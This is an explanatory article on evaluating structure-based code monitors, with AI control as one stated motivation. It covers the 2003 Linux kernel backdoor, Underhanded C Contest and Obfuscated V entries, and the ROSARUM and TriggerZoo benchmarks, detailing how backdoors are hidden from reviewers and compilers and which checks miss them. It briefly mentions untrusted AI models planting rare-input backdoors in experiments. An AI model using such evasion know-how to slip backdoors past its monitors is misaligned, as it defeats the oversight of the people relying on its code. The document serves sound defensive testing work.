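# Testing structure-based code monitors with backdoored and underhanded code

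## What a structure-based monitor sees in a program

A structure-based code monitor judges a program from its syntax, control flow or data dependences, without running it. Compilers do a little of this when they print warnings, and dedicated security tools do much more. Such a monitor is most useful for deciding whether to accept a program from an untrusted author, such as a stranger sending a patch to an open-source project or an AI model answering a programming request. Passing tests gives only limited assurance, because the tests cover only a few of the inputs the program will receive in use. In experiments on AI control, the study of how to get safe work out of AI models that may be trying to do harm, researchers have had untrusted models plant rare-input backdoors in solutions to programming problems. A backdoored solution gives wrong results on a very small share of inputs and correct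 results on the rest.

To measure how much a monitor helps in this position, a tester can collect programs whose authors hid something in them, run the structural checks on them, test the programs that pass on many inputs, and count what each stage caught. Interpreting the results requires knowing what the checks examine. A monitor works on structures that a tool builds from the program's text. The four standard ones are the syntax tree, the control-flow graph, the dependence graph and the code property graph.

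### Backdoors and underhanded code

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an author deliberately puts into a program and that a particular input or condition triggers. InfoQ's *A Look Back at the Linux Kernel Backdoor* (2013) gives the narrower, more familiar meaning, an intentional vulnerability that lets unauthorized users into a system. In the wider sense, a program that gives a wrong answer for one chosen input also has a backdoor, even if nobody gains access.

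A backdoor's trigger is the input or condition that activates it, and its payload is what the program then does. If no test supplies the trigger, the program behaves normally throughout testing. Even if a test does supply it, the tester may notice nothing, because the payload changes something the test does not check.

Underhanded code is readable source code that looks correct but misbehaves by design, and that could pass for an honest mistake. Programmers write it for sport in competitions such as the Underhanded C Contest. Wheeler (2020) gathered public examples in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research non-profit, and found that many exploit errors that developers in the language already make by accident, which gives the programmer an excuse if a reviewer spots the problem.

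Wheeler left obfuscated code out of the collection. Such code is obviously hard to read, so a reviewer can reject it for that reason alone, without analyzing it. One tool that Wheeler mentions converts any JavaScript program into a string that uses only six different punctuation marks. The difference between obfuscated and readable code is smaller for an automated monitor, because a parser handles both equally easily, but an author who must also get past a human reviewer has to write readable code.

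### Two lines in the Linux kernel

A well-documented real case dates from November 2003, when someone added two lines to a copy of the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Jonathan Corbet wrote the attempt up at the time for the news site LWN, and ten years later Edward Felten retold it in Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*. The lines themselves appear in McVoy (2003), in *BK2CVS problem*, the mailing-list thread in which kernel developers worked out what had happened:

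```c
if ((options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) && (current->uid = 0))
        retval = -EINVAL;
```

They were in `wait4`, a function that a program calls to wait for a child process, one it has started, to stop or exit. The caller passes in `options`, a number made up of yes-or-no flags. `current` is the kernel's record of the calling process, and `current->uid` is the user ID of that process's owner. User 0 is root, the administrator, who may do anything on the machine. `retval` holds the function's return value, and `EINVAL` is the error code for an invalid argument.

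The added line sets the caller's user ID to 0 because it uses `=`, which assigns in C, instead of `==`, which compares. Its trigger is a call with exactly these two flags, and its payload is to make the calling process root. A quick reader could mistake the code for a check that returns an error if the caller has set both flags and is root. The genuine function has a similar check. In Debian's *exit.c* for kernel version 2.4.14, a couple of years older than the attacked version, `wait4` immediately returns `EINVAL` if `options` contains anything beyond five permitted flags.

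`__WCLONE` restricts the wait to one kind of child, and `__WALL` extends it to every kind. According to the current manual page, Debian's *wait.2*, the kernel ignores `__WCLONE` when `__WALL` is also present. Legitimate programs therefore have no reason to combine them, but an attacker can still pass both. Princeton CITP describes the combination as forbidden by the documentation, which is a little too strong.

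The CVE catalogue of known software flaws, as reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2003-1161* (2003), lists the backdoor as a way for local users to raise their privileges. The attacker would already have needed a foothold on the machine. (A news report from that week, by Miller and Barr, in *Linux kernel development process thwarts subversion attempt*, wrongly gave the danger as a remote takeover.)

Typing `=` instead of `==` is one of the most common mistakes in C, and readers of Felten's article argued over whether a tired developer might have made it here. One reader objected that the code would make no sense even with `==`, because it would forbid a harmless combination of flags, and only for root.

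### The syntax tree

A syntax tree is the parsed form of source code, showing how expressions and statements nest. Each operator becomes a node, with the things it operates on below it. Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network*, describe the tree as keeping a program's grammatical structure while leaving out irrelevant details such as comments. For the kernel lines it looks like this:

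```
if
├── condition: &&
│     ├── ==
│     │     ├── options
│     │     └── __WCLONE | __WALL
│     └── =                  (an honest check would have == here)
│           ├── current->uid
│           └── 0
└── body: =
      ├── retval
      └── -EINVAL
```

The malicious version differs from the innocent one by a single missing character in a line of nearly sixty characters. That omission changes a node in the syntax tree from a comparison to an assignment. A check that walks the tree and reports every assignment inside a condition will find this one regardless of how the author spaced the line.

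The GNU compiler, gcc, has a warning for this mistake, but it prints none if brackets enclose the assignment, because C programmers sometimes assign inside a condition on purpose and use the brackets to show that they meant it. Tomas Szepe pointed out the brackets in McVoy's thread the same night. As a commenter under Felten's article explained, the line would not have compiled without them, because `&&` binds more tightly than `=` and C would have read the line as an attempt to assign 0 to the result of the whole `&&` expression. Plenty of programmers would also have put the same brackets around an honest comparison. The brackets are therefore weaker evidence of intent than Gervase Markham suggested in LWN's *Comments on "An attempt to backdoor the kernel"*, where he called them strictly unnecessary and concluded that the attacker must have known how to silence the compiler.

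Stricter rules than gcc's already existed. In *How a backdoor in the Linux kernel was thwarted, from RISKS*, Jones (2003) noted that voting-system standards banned embedded assignments altogether and that source-code checkers were good at finding them in C. Jones also expected that an attacker this skilled would write a backdoor that complied with such a rule.

### The control-flow graph

A control-flow graph shows the orders in which a program's statements can run. Its nodes are basic blocks, stretches of code that run straight through, and an edge leads from each block to every block that can run next.

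C evaluates the two sides of `&&` from left to right and skips the right side if the left is false. The single `if` in the kernel therefore becomes two tests, one after the other:

```
[1] options == both flags?   no  -> go to [4]
                             yes -> go to [2]
[2] uid = 0; result nonzero? no  -> go to [4]
                             yes -> go to [3]   (never happens)
[3] retval = -EINVAL                go to [4]
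[4] retval = -ECHILD                (the original next line)
```

Almost every call that gets this far goes from block 1 to block 4. A call with the two flags goes through block 2, where the process becomes root. In C, an assignment evaluates to the value assigned, here 0, which counts as false, so block 3 never runs. The function then continues to its usual line, which sets the return value to `ECHILD`, the error for having no child to wait for. Some tools keep a whole condition in one node, so their graphs have no separate rare path, and the assignment sits in a block that every call passes through.

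Even in the finer graph, putting `==` back leaves the blocks and edges unchanged, so a monitor that used only the graph's shape could not distinguish the two versions of the kernel. Rarely taken paths are also ordinary in honest code, which has many branches for errors that seldom occur.

The edge from block 2 to block 3 does stand out because no call can take it, but to find it a tool has to work out values as well as execution orders. A reader in the LWN comments suggested a similar check, in which the compiler would complain whenever part of a condition has a constant value, as `(current->uid = 0)` always does. Another reader replied with honest code that would draw the same complaint. In that example, a variable records whether some feature is active, and on machines built without the feature the name stands for 0. Portable C programs do this a lot, so the check would raise many false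 alarms.

### The dependence graph

A dependence graph shows which statements supply values to others and which decide whether others run. Farmer and colleagues call the first kind of relationship a data dependence and the second a control dependence. Both kinds are relevant to the kernel example, and the data dependences distinguish its two versions, which the shape of the control-flow graph could not do.

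With `==`, the condition reads the user ID, so a data edge runs into it from wherever the kernel last set that value. With `=`, the condition writes the user ID, and edges run out of it to each later statement that checks the ID before allowing something. Most of those statements are in other functions and files, so a tool that builds its graph one function at a time will miss the edges to them and show only a write to a record that persists after the call returns.

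The control edge shows that whether the write happens depends on `options`, which the caller chooses. No data passes from `options` to the write, since the value written is always 0, so an analysis that follows only data edges finds no connection between what the attacker supplies and what the attacker gets.

There is also no data-flow edge from `retval = -EINVAL` to a later use, because the next line overwrites `retval` before any statement reads it. Chad Kitching noticed this in McVoy's thread. The value would also have gone unused if the condition had contained `==` instead of `=`, and the two lines would then have had no effect. A validation check that cannot change anything is a fair reason to examine a patch more closely, although legitimate programs accumulate dead code too.

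A monitor can treat the write itself as suspicious only if someone has specified which values carry privilege. Richard Johnson, another poster in the thread, proposed scanning the kernel automatically for accesses to `current`, ignoring the expected patterns and reviewing the rest by hand. The scan would have to ignore ordinary writes even in `wait4`, whose 2.4.14 version assigns to fields of `current` in four places, twice to change the state of the process and twice to add up processor time. Neither the function nor the rest of its file touches `uid`, so a rule limited to that field would have flagged only the inserted line there.

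Johnson also noted that the scheme is limited because a clever programmer can create a pointer that reaches the same record by a path that is difficult to follow. A second name for one record is not unusual in C, and even the `wait4` without the backdoor copies `current` into a variable called `tsk` before looking through the children. The accuracy of the dependence graph depends on how well the tool can work out when two names refer to the same memory, which is hard to do exactly in a program the size of a kernel.

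### The code property graph

A code property graph combines a program's syntax tree, control-flow graph and dependence graph into one searchable graph. Its nodes represent parts of the program, and its different types of edges show which parts contain others, which can run after others, and which depend on others. Farmer and colleagues generate their graphs with a tool called Joern and count 44 node types and 20 edge types in the specification.

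One search can combine conditions from all three structures. For the kernel line, an analyst could search for an assignment that sits inside a condition, writes to a user ID, and runs only if a test on one of the caller's arguments succeeds. Each condition alone would match a lot of legitimate code, because programmers assign inside conditions deliberately, the kernel has routines for changing user IDs, and most of what a system call does depends on its arguments. The combination should be far rarer, so a reviewer could read every match.

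However, someone has to think of the search beforehand. Wienczkowski (2026), in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, a survey of 55 studies, observes that analysts have to construct these searches by hand and that the searches do not adjust to the results of later testing. The search above is easy to write for anyone who has read about the 2003 attempt, but it would have been much less obvious in October 2003.

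### The test that would have exposed it

Ordinary use would not have revealed the backdoor. Programs call `wait4` all the time, for instance when a shell waits for a command to finish, but they do not pass this pair of flags. The lines around the insertion match version 2.4.14, so that version can be used to work out what a successful test needed.

First, `options` had to equal the two flags exactly. Adding a third, even a permitted one, makes the comparison false. Second, the process could not have a child that matched the call, because then the function returns, or goes back to waiting, before it reaches the inserted lines. Third, the process had to belong to an ordinary user, since a process that is already root gains nothing.

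A short test can therefore expose the backdoor. An ordinary user's process with no children calls `wait4` with both flags and no others, then checks its user ID. The user ID check is essential because the call returns `ECHILD` with or without the two added lines, and that is the correct result for a process that has nothing to wait for. A test suite that compared only return values could have triggered the backdoor and recorded a pass.

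A tester who knows the five permitted flags can quickly find the right `options` value by trying all 2⁵ = 32 legal values. A tester who picks at random from the 2³² values that fit in a 32-bit integer will hit the right one about once in 4.3 billion calls, which is why fuzzing (automated testing with large numbers of generated inputs) usually relies on some guidance beyond chance.

### How the change came to light

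A script exposed the backdoor by comparing two copies of the code, not by analysing or testing it. The kernel's developers kept their master copy in a version-control system called BitKeeper. Larry McVoy's company, BitMover, made BitKeeper and also maintained a public duplicate in an older system, CVS, for people who preferred it. Someone broke into the public machine and edited the duplicate. Every night the script compared checksums (short values computed from a file's contents, which change if the contents do) for the public files and BitMover's own, and sent an email if they differed. On 5 November it flagged `exit.c`, the file that contains `wait4`.

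In Princeton CITP's slightly different account, McVoy noticed a change that had no pointer to a record of approval. By McVoy's own account, the script came first, and he found the missing pointers when he then checked the file's history. The history attributed the edit to David Miller, a known kernel developer, who denied making it. The method worked because BitMover had a clean copy to compare against, which someone deciding whether to accept a new program from an untrusted author does not have.

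The thread also gives some idea of how well people read such code. In his first message, McVoy called the matter no big deal and did not include the changed lines. He posted them after another developer, Matthew Dharm, asked what they were. Ten minutes later Zwane Mwaikambo replied that they looked odd, and fifteen minutes after that Kitching explained that they set the user ID to zero. McVoy answered that he had missed the assignment, even though he had been looking at the two lines on their own and knew that somebody had put them there improperly. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, told Miller and Barr that a change like this in a project's core CVS tree could be very hard to detect, being "two lines of code out of five million".

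## Collecting disguised samples that work

A tester needs dozens of disguised programs to measure what share of them a monitor catches, and the kernel backdoor of 2003 is only one. Programmers have been writing such programs for contests since 2004. Researchers have also collected real backdoors from routers and servers, and planted artificial ones in legitimate software. The collections differ in how well the misbehaviour is hidden and how rarely it occurs, and a few of the published samples do not misbehave at all.

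### The Underhanded C Contest

Scott Craver, who teaches at Binghamton University and specialises in information security, ran the Underhanded C Contest from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015, posting on its website as XcottCraver. In the Underhanded C Contest's *FAQ*, Craver credits the idea to an earlier contest for programs that miscount votes on election day, and recalls being impressed that such a short program could fail on one specific day and so escape notice in testing. Each year Craver set a simple task with a treacherous side:

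| Year | What the program should do | What it should secretly do |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Process an image | Add a hidden fingerprint |
| 2006 | Count the words in a text file | Run very slowly on one operating system |
| 2007 | Encrypt a file | Encrypt a small share of files weakly |
| 2008 | Black out parts of an image | Leave the blacked-out parts recoverable |
| 2009 | Process airline luggage records | Lose a record when a clerk types a certain comment |
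| 2013 | Measure how closely two users of a social network are connected | Report the attacker as close to everyone |
| 2014 | Copy posts that match a secret surveillance order | Let the user find out |
| 2015 | Compare a radiation scan of a warhead with a reference scan | Accept a fake warhead |

The contest's rules changed little from year to year. The Underhanded C Contest (2015) gave more points to short, readable code, because hiding a bug there is more impressive. An entry also scored higher if the bug, once found, could pass for an innocent mistake, and if the code still looked innocent under syntax colouring, which code editors use to show comments, text and numbers in different colours. The judges valued a visual trick, such as a letter l in place of a digit 1, as highly as one that exploits an obscure rule of C. Entrants had to explain the trick in a separate file so that the judges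 could first read the code without knowing about the bug.

The Underhanded C Contest judges preferred short programs but sometimes chose long ones. In 2005 they gave joint first place to a huge, sophisticated program and a simpler one. According to the 2007 rules, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Weak Crypto Contest* (2007), a source file of over 200 lines was unlikely to win, but a big program won that year.

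The 2007 task comes closest to a rare-input backdoor, because the rules fixed the rarity: between 1% and 0.01% of encrypted files had to be weak. As the Underhanded C Contest explains, the winner, Emmanuel Colbus, used a wrong declaration of a standard function:

```c
extern time_t time(void);
```

The real `time` function takes one argument, an address at which to store the current time. Colbus declared it as taking none, so the program passes none, and the function uses whatever is next in memory as the address. This overwrites a one-byte debugging switch with the lowest byte of the time in seconds. About once in 256 runs, this turns debugging on and the program prints the encryption key. Because the program has already closed its standard output, the key goes into the encrypted file, among random bytes that help hide it. Two runners-up also produced weak files about once in 256 runs, each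 because a particular byte was sometimes zero.

John Meacham won the 2008 Underhanded C Contest with a 55-line program that blacks out part of an image. The image format writes each brightness value in ordinary digits, and the program replaces every digit in the chosen area with a 0. A dark value such as 7 becomes 0, and a bright one such as 255 becomes 000. Both display as black, but anyone who opens the file as text can see how many digits each value used to have, which is enough to recover black lettering on white paper. Meacham pointed out in a comment on the contest site that he had a good excuse for working character by character, because it avoided a problem with a standard input function. The program leaks on every image, so it has no rare trigger input to search for, but a tester can use it to check whether a test detects wrong output.

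Alex Olson's winning entry of 2013 is 54 lines long and spread over two files, which disagree about one function:

```c
void ValidateAccount(const user user, int *isEnabled);  /* one file */
void ValidateAccount(const user user, long *is_valid)   /* the other */
```

The function compares an account's name with the text `!!INVALID!!` to check whether a moderator has disabled the account. It writes the result as a `long`, which takes eight bytes on the machines Olson had in mind, into space the caller set aside for a four-byte `int`. The extra four bytes overwrite the next variable, which holds the distance between the two users. If the attacker's account name comes before `!!INVALID!!` in C's ordering of text, these bytes set that distance to the best possible value. An account named `!!!` then has full access to everyone, even if it has no friends. The 2015 winner, Linus Åkesson, also made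 two files use different sizes for the same number.

### What the contest site leaves out

Craver's site has only some of the entries. Wheeler found winners, runners-up and a few others there, asked for the rest, and had not received them when the 2020 report went to press. XcottCraver (2014), in *The 7th Underhanded C Contest is now Open* and its accompanying posts, counts over 100 entries for 2008 but prints code from only three. XcottCraver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, counts over 40 for 2015 and prints code from eleven.

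The judges favored code that passes inspection, so the published entries are mostly the hardest cases, and a monitor will probably catch a smaller share of them than of all submissions. In 2007 the selection was directly relevant to automatic checks, because all the entries on the winners' page had survived compiler warnings. The bias is weaker among the runners-up, some of which Craver included for entertainment. One 2013 entry used an antiquated C feature to hide live code in a comment, and Craver remarked that there was no way to conceal the strange line.

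The judges' sense of humour may also have shaped the sample. They gave extra points for spite, such as misbehaviour inside an error-checking routine, and many of the published tricks are in logging, validation or debugging code. An attacker outside the contest would not have this incentive and could put the same trick anywhere.

Different entries also use the same tricks. About a third of the 2015 submissions relied on NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0. Checking whether NaN is less than a threshold always returns false, so a program that rejects a warhead only if its score is below the threshold will accept one whose score is NaN. A monitor that recognised only this trick would catch about a third of that year's entries, so testers should count distinct tricks as well as programs.

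Many of the posts print only the incriminating lines. Those lines are enough to understand the trick, but a tester needs the whole program to build its graphs and run it. Meacham published the full source elsewhere, and other winners may have done the same.

### The other contests

The vote-counting contest that inspired Craver was Daniel Horn's Obfuscated V Contest of 2004, the earliest of its kind that Wheeler found. Its website has the code of every entry that the judges scored, the clumsy ones included, so it gives a fairer picture of what a mixed group of programmers will produce. Wheeler obtained 40 usable samples from it, mostly in C. (Two are Wheeler's own, and one is Craver's.)

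Few of the 40 samples combine a rare trigger with a good disguise. Nine miscount only on election day. The other 31 give wrong answers in some cases whatever the date, and Wheeler notes that good tests would expose all of them. Wheeler judged six of the nine suspicious on sight, for instance because the author had redefined a language keyword. That leaves three, one of which reworks another.

Other contests include languages and kinds of deception that the C contests don't cover. The JavaScript Misdirection Contest of 2015 drew 40 entries, 34 of them valid. Many hid the malicious code in a block of Base64, an encoding that turns arbitrary data into ordinary characters, and passed the block off as a seed or key. A syntax tree represents such a block as one long constant, so these entries test whether a monitor examines the contents of strings. Several authors put a StackOverflow link in a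 comment beside the odd code, since reviewers are used to seeing unusual lines explained that way. The samples are hard to obtain because the contest site had gone offline by 2019, and Wheeler's download script did not fetch the entries, which were on another site.

The Underhanded Solidity Coding Contest, first held in 2017, used Solidity, a language for programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Many entries gave a variable the same name as something built into the language, such as `now`, so that a reader would confuse the two. Solidity's developers had added a warning about this shortly before the contest, and they used the results to improve their tools. A tester who reuses these samples should record the compiler version, because a newer compiler may flag code that an older one accepted.

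The Underhanded Crypto Contest ran from 2014 to 2018, and all its entries are public. Many winners exploited weaknesses in the cryptography itself, and Wheeler concluded that only specialists could review such code properly. A program that correctly implements a weak cryptographic method may have no structural flaw, so these entries are better for finding the limits of structural checks than for ranking them.

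Wheeler also lists smaller sources. In an informal contest on StackExchange, entrants had to write programs that print the first ten numbers of a sequence on every day except 1 April, when they print a greeting instead. A contest for the Rust language opened in December 2016, but its organizers extended the deadline and never posted a sample.

### Real and planted backdoors in large programs

Contest entries are small, and someone hiding a backdoor in real software usually has far more code to hide it in. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ROSARUM, a benchmark of full-sized programs for evaluating the ROSA tool, which finds backdoors by fuzzing. The benchmark contains 17 backdoors: seven from real products or attacks and ten that researchers wrote for the purpose.

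Even the seven samples took a lot of work to collect. The team followed up 15 reports of backdoors, 11 from research papers, three from news reports and one from a public database. Four samples were no longer available. Six of the remaining 11 did not run on ordinary Linux PCs. The team ported four of those but gave up on the other two, which needed missing libraries and devices. They then dropped two of the nine that were left. One, in a Trendnet product, was not a backdoor, although earlier research had listed it as one. Its suspicious built-in password turned out to be a harmless way of handling accounts whose owners had left the credentials empty.

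The other was the backdoor in xz, a data-compression package, discovered in 2024. It works only for someone with the attacker's private cryptographic key, so no fuzzer could trigger it in a reasonable time. Leaving it out makes sense in a benchmark for fuzzing, but it removes what was probably the most carefully hidden of the real cases.

Four of the seven authentic backdoors come from router software and three from attacks on the distribution of server programs. Specific inputs trigger them. In vsFTPd, a file server, any username containing the characters `:)` opens a shell with full administrator rights. In a D-Link router, a secret value in one field of a web request bypasses the password check.

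Kokkonis and colleagues asked a researcher who had not worked on ROSA to plant nine of the ten synthetic backdoors in programs from an existing fuzzing benchmark. They then ran ROSA without knowing how the backdoors worked, so they could not tune it to the test. The tenth is the team's own teaching example, a version of the Unix command `sudo` that accepts the password `let_me_in` from anyone.

Each sample consists of a safe version of the program and two patches. One patch inserts the backdoor, and the other puts a marker in its place that prints a fixed message whenever an input reaches that point. The safe version lets a tester check whether a monitor is flagging the backdoor or something already in the program. The marked version shows whether a given input triggers the backdoor, so if a test misses a backdoor, the tester can tell whether the test never supplied the trigger or supplied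 it but failed to detect the effect. A structural monitor should be given only the safe and backdoored versions, because the marker would reveal the backdoor's location.

ROSARUM's backdoors are hidden by the amount of code around them, in compiled programs that range from 2.5 to about 80 megabytes. They are not underhanded in the contest sense, because anyone who reads the few lines added to `sudo`, for example, will see what they do, and their author could hardly claim they were a mistake. A monitor might therefore do well on ROSARUM and badly on contest entries, or the reverse.

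### Logic bombs in Android apps

Kokkonis and colleagues say that no tool can yet plant non-trivial backdoors automatically, which keeps their collection small. Samhi, Bissyandé and Klein (2022), in *TriggerZoo*, had already automated a simpler task. Their tool, AndroBomb, inserts logic bombs, which are pieces of malicious code that run only under particular circumstances, into Android apps. They tried it on 2,000 apps from Google Play and succeeded with 406. Most of the failures occurred when the repackaging software could not process the app.

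AndroBomb combines one of ten kinds of trigger, such as a date, a location or an incoming text message, with one of 14 kinds of action. The action counts as malicious in 240 of the apps, for example sending the phone's identification number by text message, and is harmless in the other 166, for example displaying a fixed text. Testers can use the harmless group to measure false alarms, since a monitor that flags every unusual condition will flag these apps too. Samhi and colleagues also recorded where they inserted each piece of code and which original app it came from. They give the apps only to researchers who have authenticated themselves, to discourage misuse.

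Some of the triggers check for common conditions, such as whether the phone has a camera or the screen is on. Because AndroBomb wrote every sample, a detector trained on them might learn only patterns specific to AndroBomb, which would not help against a human attacker. AndroBomb also altered the harmless apps, which partly guards against this.

### Checking each sample

A tester should not take any of these programs on trust. Before counting a sample, it is worth confirming that the misbehaviour happens, that the trigger is known, that the program passes ordinary tests, and that an honest version exists for comparison. Wheeler discovered why when matching the Obfuscated V entries to the contest's own summaries of them. Four summaries were wrong, misleading or incomplete:

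- For Geir Thomassen's entry, the summary described a redefinition of the symbol that marks the end of a file. The published code contains no such redefinition and no attack, so Wheeler left it out.
- For Ryan Cumings's entry, the summary blamed a letter O swapped with a digit 0. The swap is there, but the miscount comes from a remainder operation that sends every vote to one of two rows in a table.
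- Travis Fisher's source code is correct. The attack was in the command that compiled it, which the site had not recorded. Horn supplied a substitute after Wheeler asked, the original having been lost.
- Brad Grzesiak's summary read "gets instead of equals", which sounds like a reference to the C function `gets`. The program never calls it. The trick is `=` in place of `==`.

Each of these could distort a result. A monitor that rightly passed Thomassen's program would have been scored as missing a disguised sample. A check for confusable characters might have been credited with catching Cumings's entry when it had flagged a swap that was not the cause. Running a monitor on Fisher's source file alone would have tested it on benign code, which is a reason to store the build command with every sample.

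The simplest way to confirm misbehaviour is to run the program. Kenneth Davis's entry gave correct counts in Wheeler's environment whatever its settings, but Wheeler kept it among the 40 and counted a compiler warning about it as a detection. Samhi and colleagues inspected 118 of their 406 apps by hand and found the inserted code in every one. They also installed and ran all 118 without trouble, but they do not report testing whether each trigger set off its action.

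Some samples also work only on certain types of machine. Colbus's program relies on a function reading its argument from a particular part of memory, and the published demonstration ran on a machine that reported its type as i386, the older 32-bit type of PC processor. Programs for today's 64-bit PCs normally pass the first argument in a processor register, so the same source may write somewhere else or crash. Olson's program needs a `long` to be bigger than an `int`, which is true on 64-bit Linux but not on most 32-bit systems. Building the whole collection with a single 32-bit or 64-bit setting will probably disable some of the samples.

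Finding the trigger can take more work than reading the author's note. XcottCraver complained that some entrants in 2013 gave no hint of what their bug was. Other explanations can be inexact. Craver wrote that, leaving spaces aside, Olson's attacker needs a name beginning with three exclamation marks. But `!!A` and a single `!` also come before `!!INVALID!!` in C's ordering. An error like that would skew any estimate of how often random testing should succeed.

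Rates per run can also mislead. Colbus's program misfires about once in 256 runs, but whether it misfires depends on the clock. A tester who encrypts 1,000 files in half a minute covers only about 30 different seconds, so the chance of seeing a weak file is roughly 12%, compared with 98% if the runs were independent. XcottCraver separated the 2015 entries that respond to the data from those that respond to the computer's environment, such as the system clock, the owner of a log file or the number of processors available. For the second group, the tester has to record the state of the machine along with the input.

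A program that fails ordinary tests can be stopped without a structural monitor. One Obfuscated V entry, by Michal Zalewski, gives a tenth of all votes to one candidate, and a test with a few dozen ballots would expose the wrong totals. The entry that came third in 2008 leaks the blacked-out part of any common image but fails completely on images with a wider range of colours, so a single test with such an image would be enough to reject it, though it would not reveal the leak. Contest entries come without test suites, so the tester has to write one, preferably from the task description and before reading how the trick works. Samples that fail it belong in a separate group.

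Contest entries also lack a benign version, so the tester usually has to make one by repairing the trick, for instance by changing Olson's `long` to `int`. Many Obfuscated V programs contain unrelated mistakes, such as printing a number with the wrong format code, that compilers correctly warn about. Wheeler counted a warning only if it pointed at the attack itself, reasoning that a developer might fix the other mistakes and still be left with a malicious program. Testers can apply this rule more reliably by running the monitor on both versions and discounting any warning that also appears for the repaired program.

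### The collections compared

| Collection | Size | Language | Payload | Rarity of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underhanded C Contest | Over 100 entries in 2008 and over 40 in both 2013 and 2015; only some are public | C, with some C++ | Differs by year: leaked data, weak encryption, false results | From every run (2008 winner) to 1 run in 256 (2007 winner) or a few account names (2013 winner) |
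| Obfuscated V Contest | 40 with an attack, all public | Mostly C, some C++ | Miscounted votes | Election day only in 9; any day in 31 |
| JavaScript Misdirection Contest | 34 valid entries, hard to obtain | JavaScript | Often, sending out a secret key | Varies |
| Underhanded Solidity Coding Contest | 2017 winners public | Solidity | Often, payments that bypass a program's own accounts | Varies |
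| Underhanded Crypto Contest | Entries from 2014 to 2018, all public | Mixed | Weakened cryptography | Varies |
| ROSARUM | 17 backdoors: 7 authentic, 10 synthetic | C and C++ | Mostly running the attacker's commands or opening a shell | A secret value in the input, from one special character to a whole password |
| TriggerZoo | 406 apps: 240 malicious, 166 harmless | Android apps | Stolen phone data, disrupted apps | From a set date or place to whenever the screen is on |

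## What syntax checks catch

Compiler warnings and coding rules are the easiest structural checks to run, because a tool can decide most of them from the syntax tree and variable types. Wheeler considered a small set of them for the 40 working entries from the 2004 Obfuscated V Contest and concluded that they would catch 30. Half of those detections come from running a compiler, and the rest are Wheeler's judgements of what further rules and tools would have caught.

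In *The Obfuscated V contest*, Horn (2004) asked entrants to write a vote-counting program that gives wrong totals in some candidate's favour. The program reads a string of characters in which K, B and N are votes for Kerry, Bush and Nader, candidates in that year's US presidential election. It should ignore blanks, count any other character as a vote for "Other", and print the four totals.

### Five kinds of trick

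Wheeler traced each miscount to particular lines and found that 25 of the 40 entries used one of five kinds of trick:

| Kind of trick | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misused macros | 9 | Fredrick Oehrstroem leaves the brackets out of a definition |
| Confusable characters | 7 | Alan Krueger writes `++c[l]`, with a letter l, in place of `++c[1]` |
| Reading or writing outside an array | 5 | Kester Maddock counts Bush's votes at position 4 of an array that runs from 0 to 3 |
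| Code hidden in a comment | 2 | Michael Moore ends a comment early and lays out the live code after it to look like more comment |
| `=` in place of `==` | 2 | Matti Niemenmaa's program sets a vote to K where it should check for K |

Jean-Philippe Martin's entry fits two rows, because it uses a letter l to make an array too short. Wheeler counted it as an overflow.

A macro in C is a name that the compiler replaces with other text before it parses the program. The replacement takes no account of the expression around it, which is what Oehrstroem exploited:

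```c
#define OTHER(v) !BUSH(v) && !KERRY(v) && !NADER(v)
...
if (!OTHER(input))
```

A reader expects the condition to be true when the vote is for any of the three candidates. After the replacement, the extra `!` applies only to the first term, and the condition becomes `!!BUSH(input) && !KERRY(input) && !NADER(input)`, which is true only for Bush. A reviewer normally reads the text as it was before the replacement, but a syntax tree built afterward contains the real condition.

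Confusable characters can fool a human reader, but a parser tells them apart. In `++c[l]`, the letter `l` replaces the digit `1`, so the syntax tree has a variable where the honest program has a constant. Honest programs routinely use variables as array indexes, so a rule about structure would not flag the change. The check has to examine how the name is spelled.

The other 15 entries use various tricks. One of Wheeler's own entries omits a `break`, so that votes for Other also count for a candidate. John Waymouth relied on the order in which C++ evaluates a function's arguments, which the language did not specify. Jonathan Drechsler, who came last, replaced a capital K with a lowercase k.

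### Five countermeasures

Wheeler compiled every entry with gcc 7.5.0, using its two standard bundles of warnings (`-Wall` and `-Wextra`) and seven other options. For 15 entries, gcc printed a warning that pointed to the attack itself.

Wheeler assessed four other countermeasures by reading the code:

- A naming rule forbids a lowercase l or capital O as a name. More generally, it forbids names that a reader could confuse with each other or with a number if someone swapped l with 1 or O with 0.
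- A comment rule requires an editor that colours comments differently from code, and a reformatter that stops live code from following a comment on the same line.
- A macro rule allows a macro only if an ordinary constant or function cannot do the job. The name must be in capitals, the definition must have full brackets, and several people must review it. Simple constants may be exempt.
- AddressSanitizer is a tool that monitors a program's memory while it runs and reports reads and writes outside the permitted areas. It makes the program run at about half speed. Wheeler lacked the time to run it and inferred the results from how it works.

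Several entries fall to more than one countermeasure. Adding them one at a time, using the entry-by-entry table in Wheeler's appendix, separates what each contributes:

| Countermeasure added | Entries it catches | Of these, new | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| gcc warnings | 15 | 15 | 15 (38%) |
| Naming rule | 8 | 7 | 22 (55%) |
| Comment rule | 2 | 1 | 23 (58%) |
| Macro rule | 9 | 5 | 28 (70%) |
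| AddressSanitizer | 5 | 2 | 30 (75%) |

Checks that never run the program therefore catch 28 of the 30. One of the 28, Travis Fisher's attack, is a macro defined in the command that compiles the program, so a monitor that received only the source file would catch 27.

The macro rule is by far the most restrictive item on the list, since it bans a lot of ordinary C. Compilers now warn about a few of the macros it bans. GCC's current manual, *Options to Request or Suppress Warnings*, lists a warning called `-Wkeyword-macro` for programs that redefine a language keyword. Chris Ruppert's entry redefines `break`, and none of the gcc warnings Wheeler saw in 2020 was specific enough to count as a detection.

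### The two that need a run

Only AddressSanitizer was expected to catch the entries by Matthew Eastman and Kester Maddock. In Eastman's, `givenTime` is a pointer, which holds the address of a time. The statement `givenTime--` moves the pointer to the neighbouring piece of memory, where the votes are, though it looks as if it moves the time back by one second. A later line writes to that memory. The comments beside both lines make them sound reasonable, and gcc gives no warning because all the types are valid.

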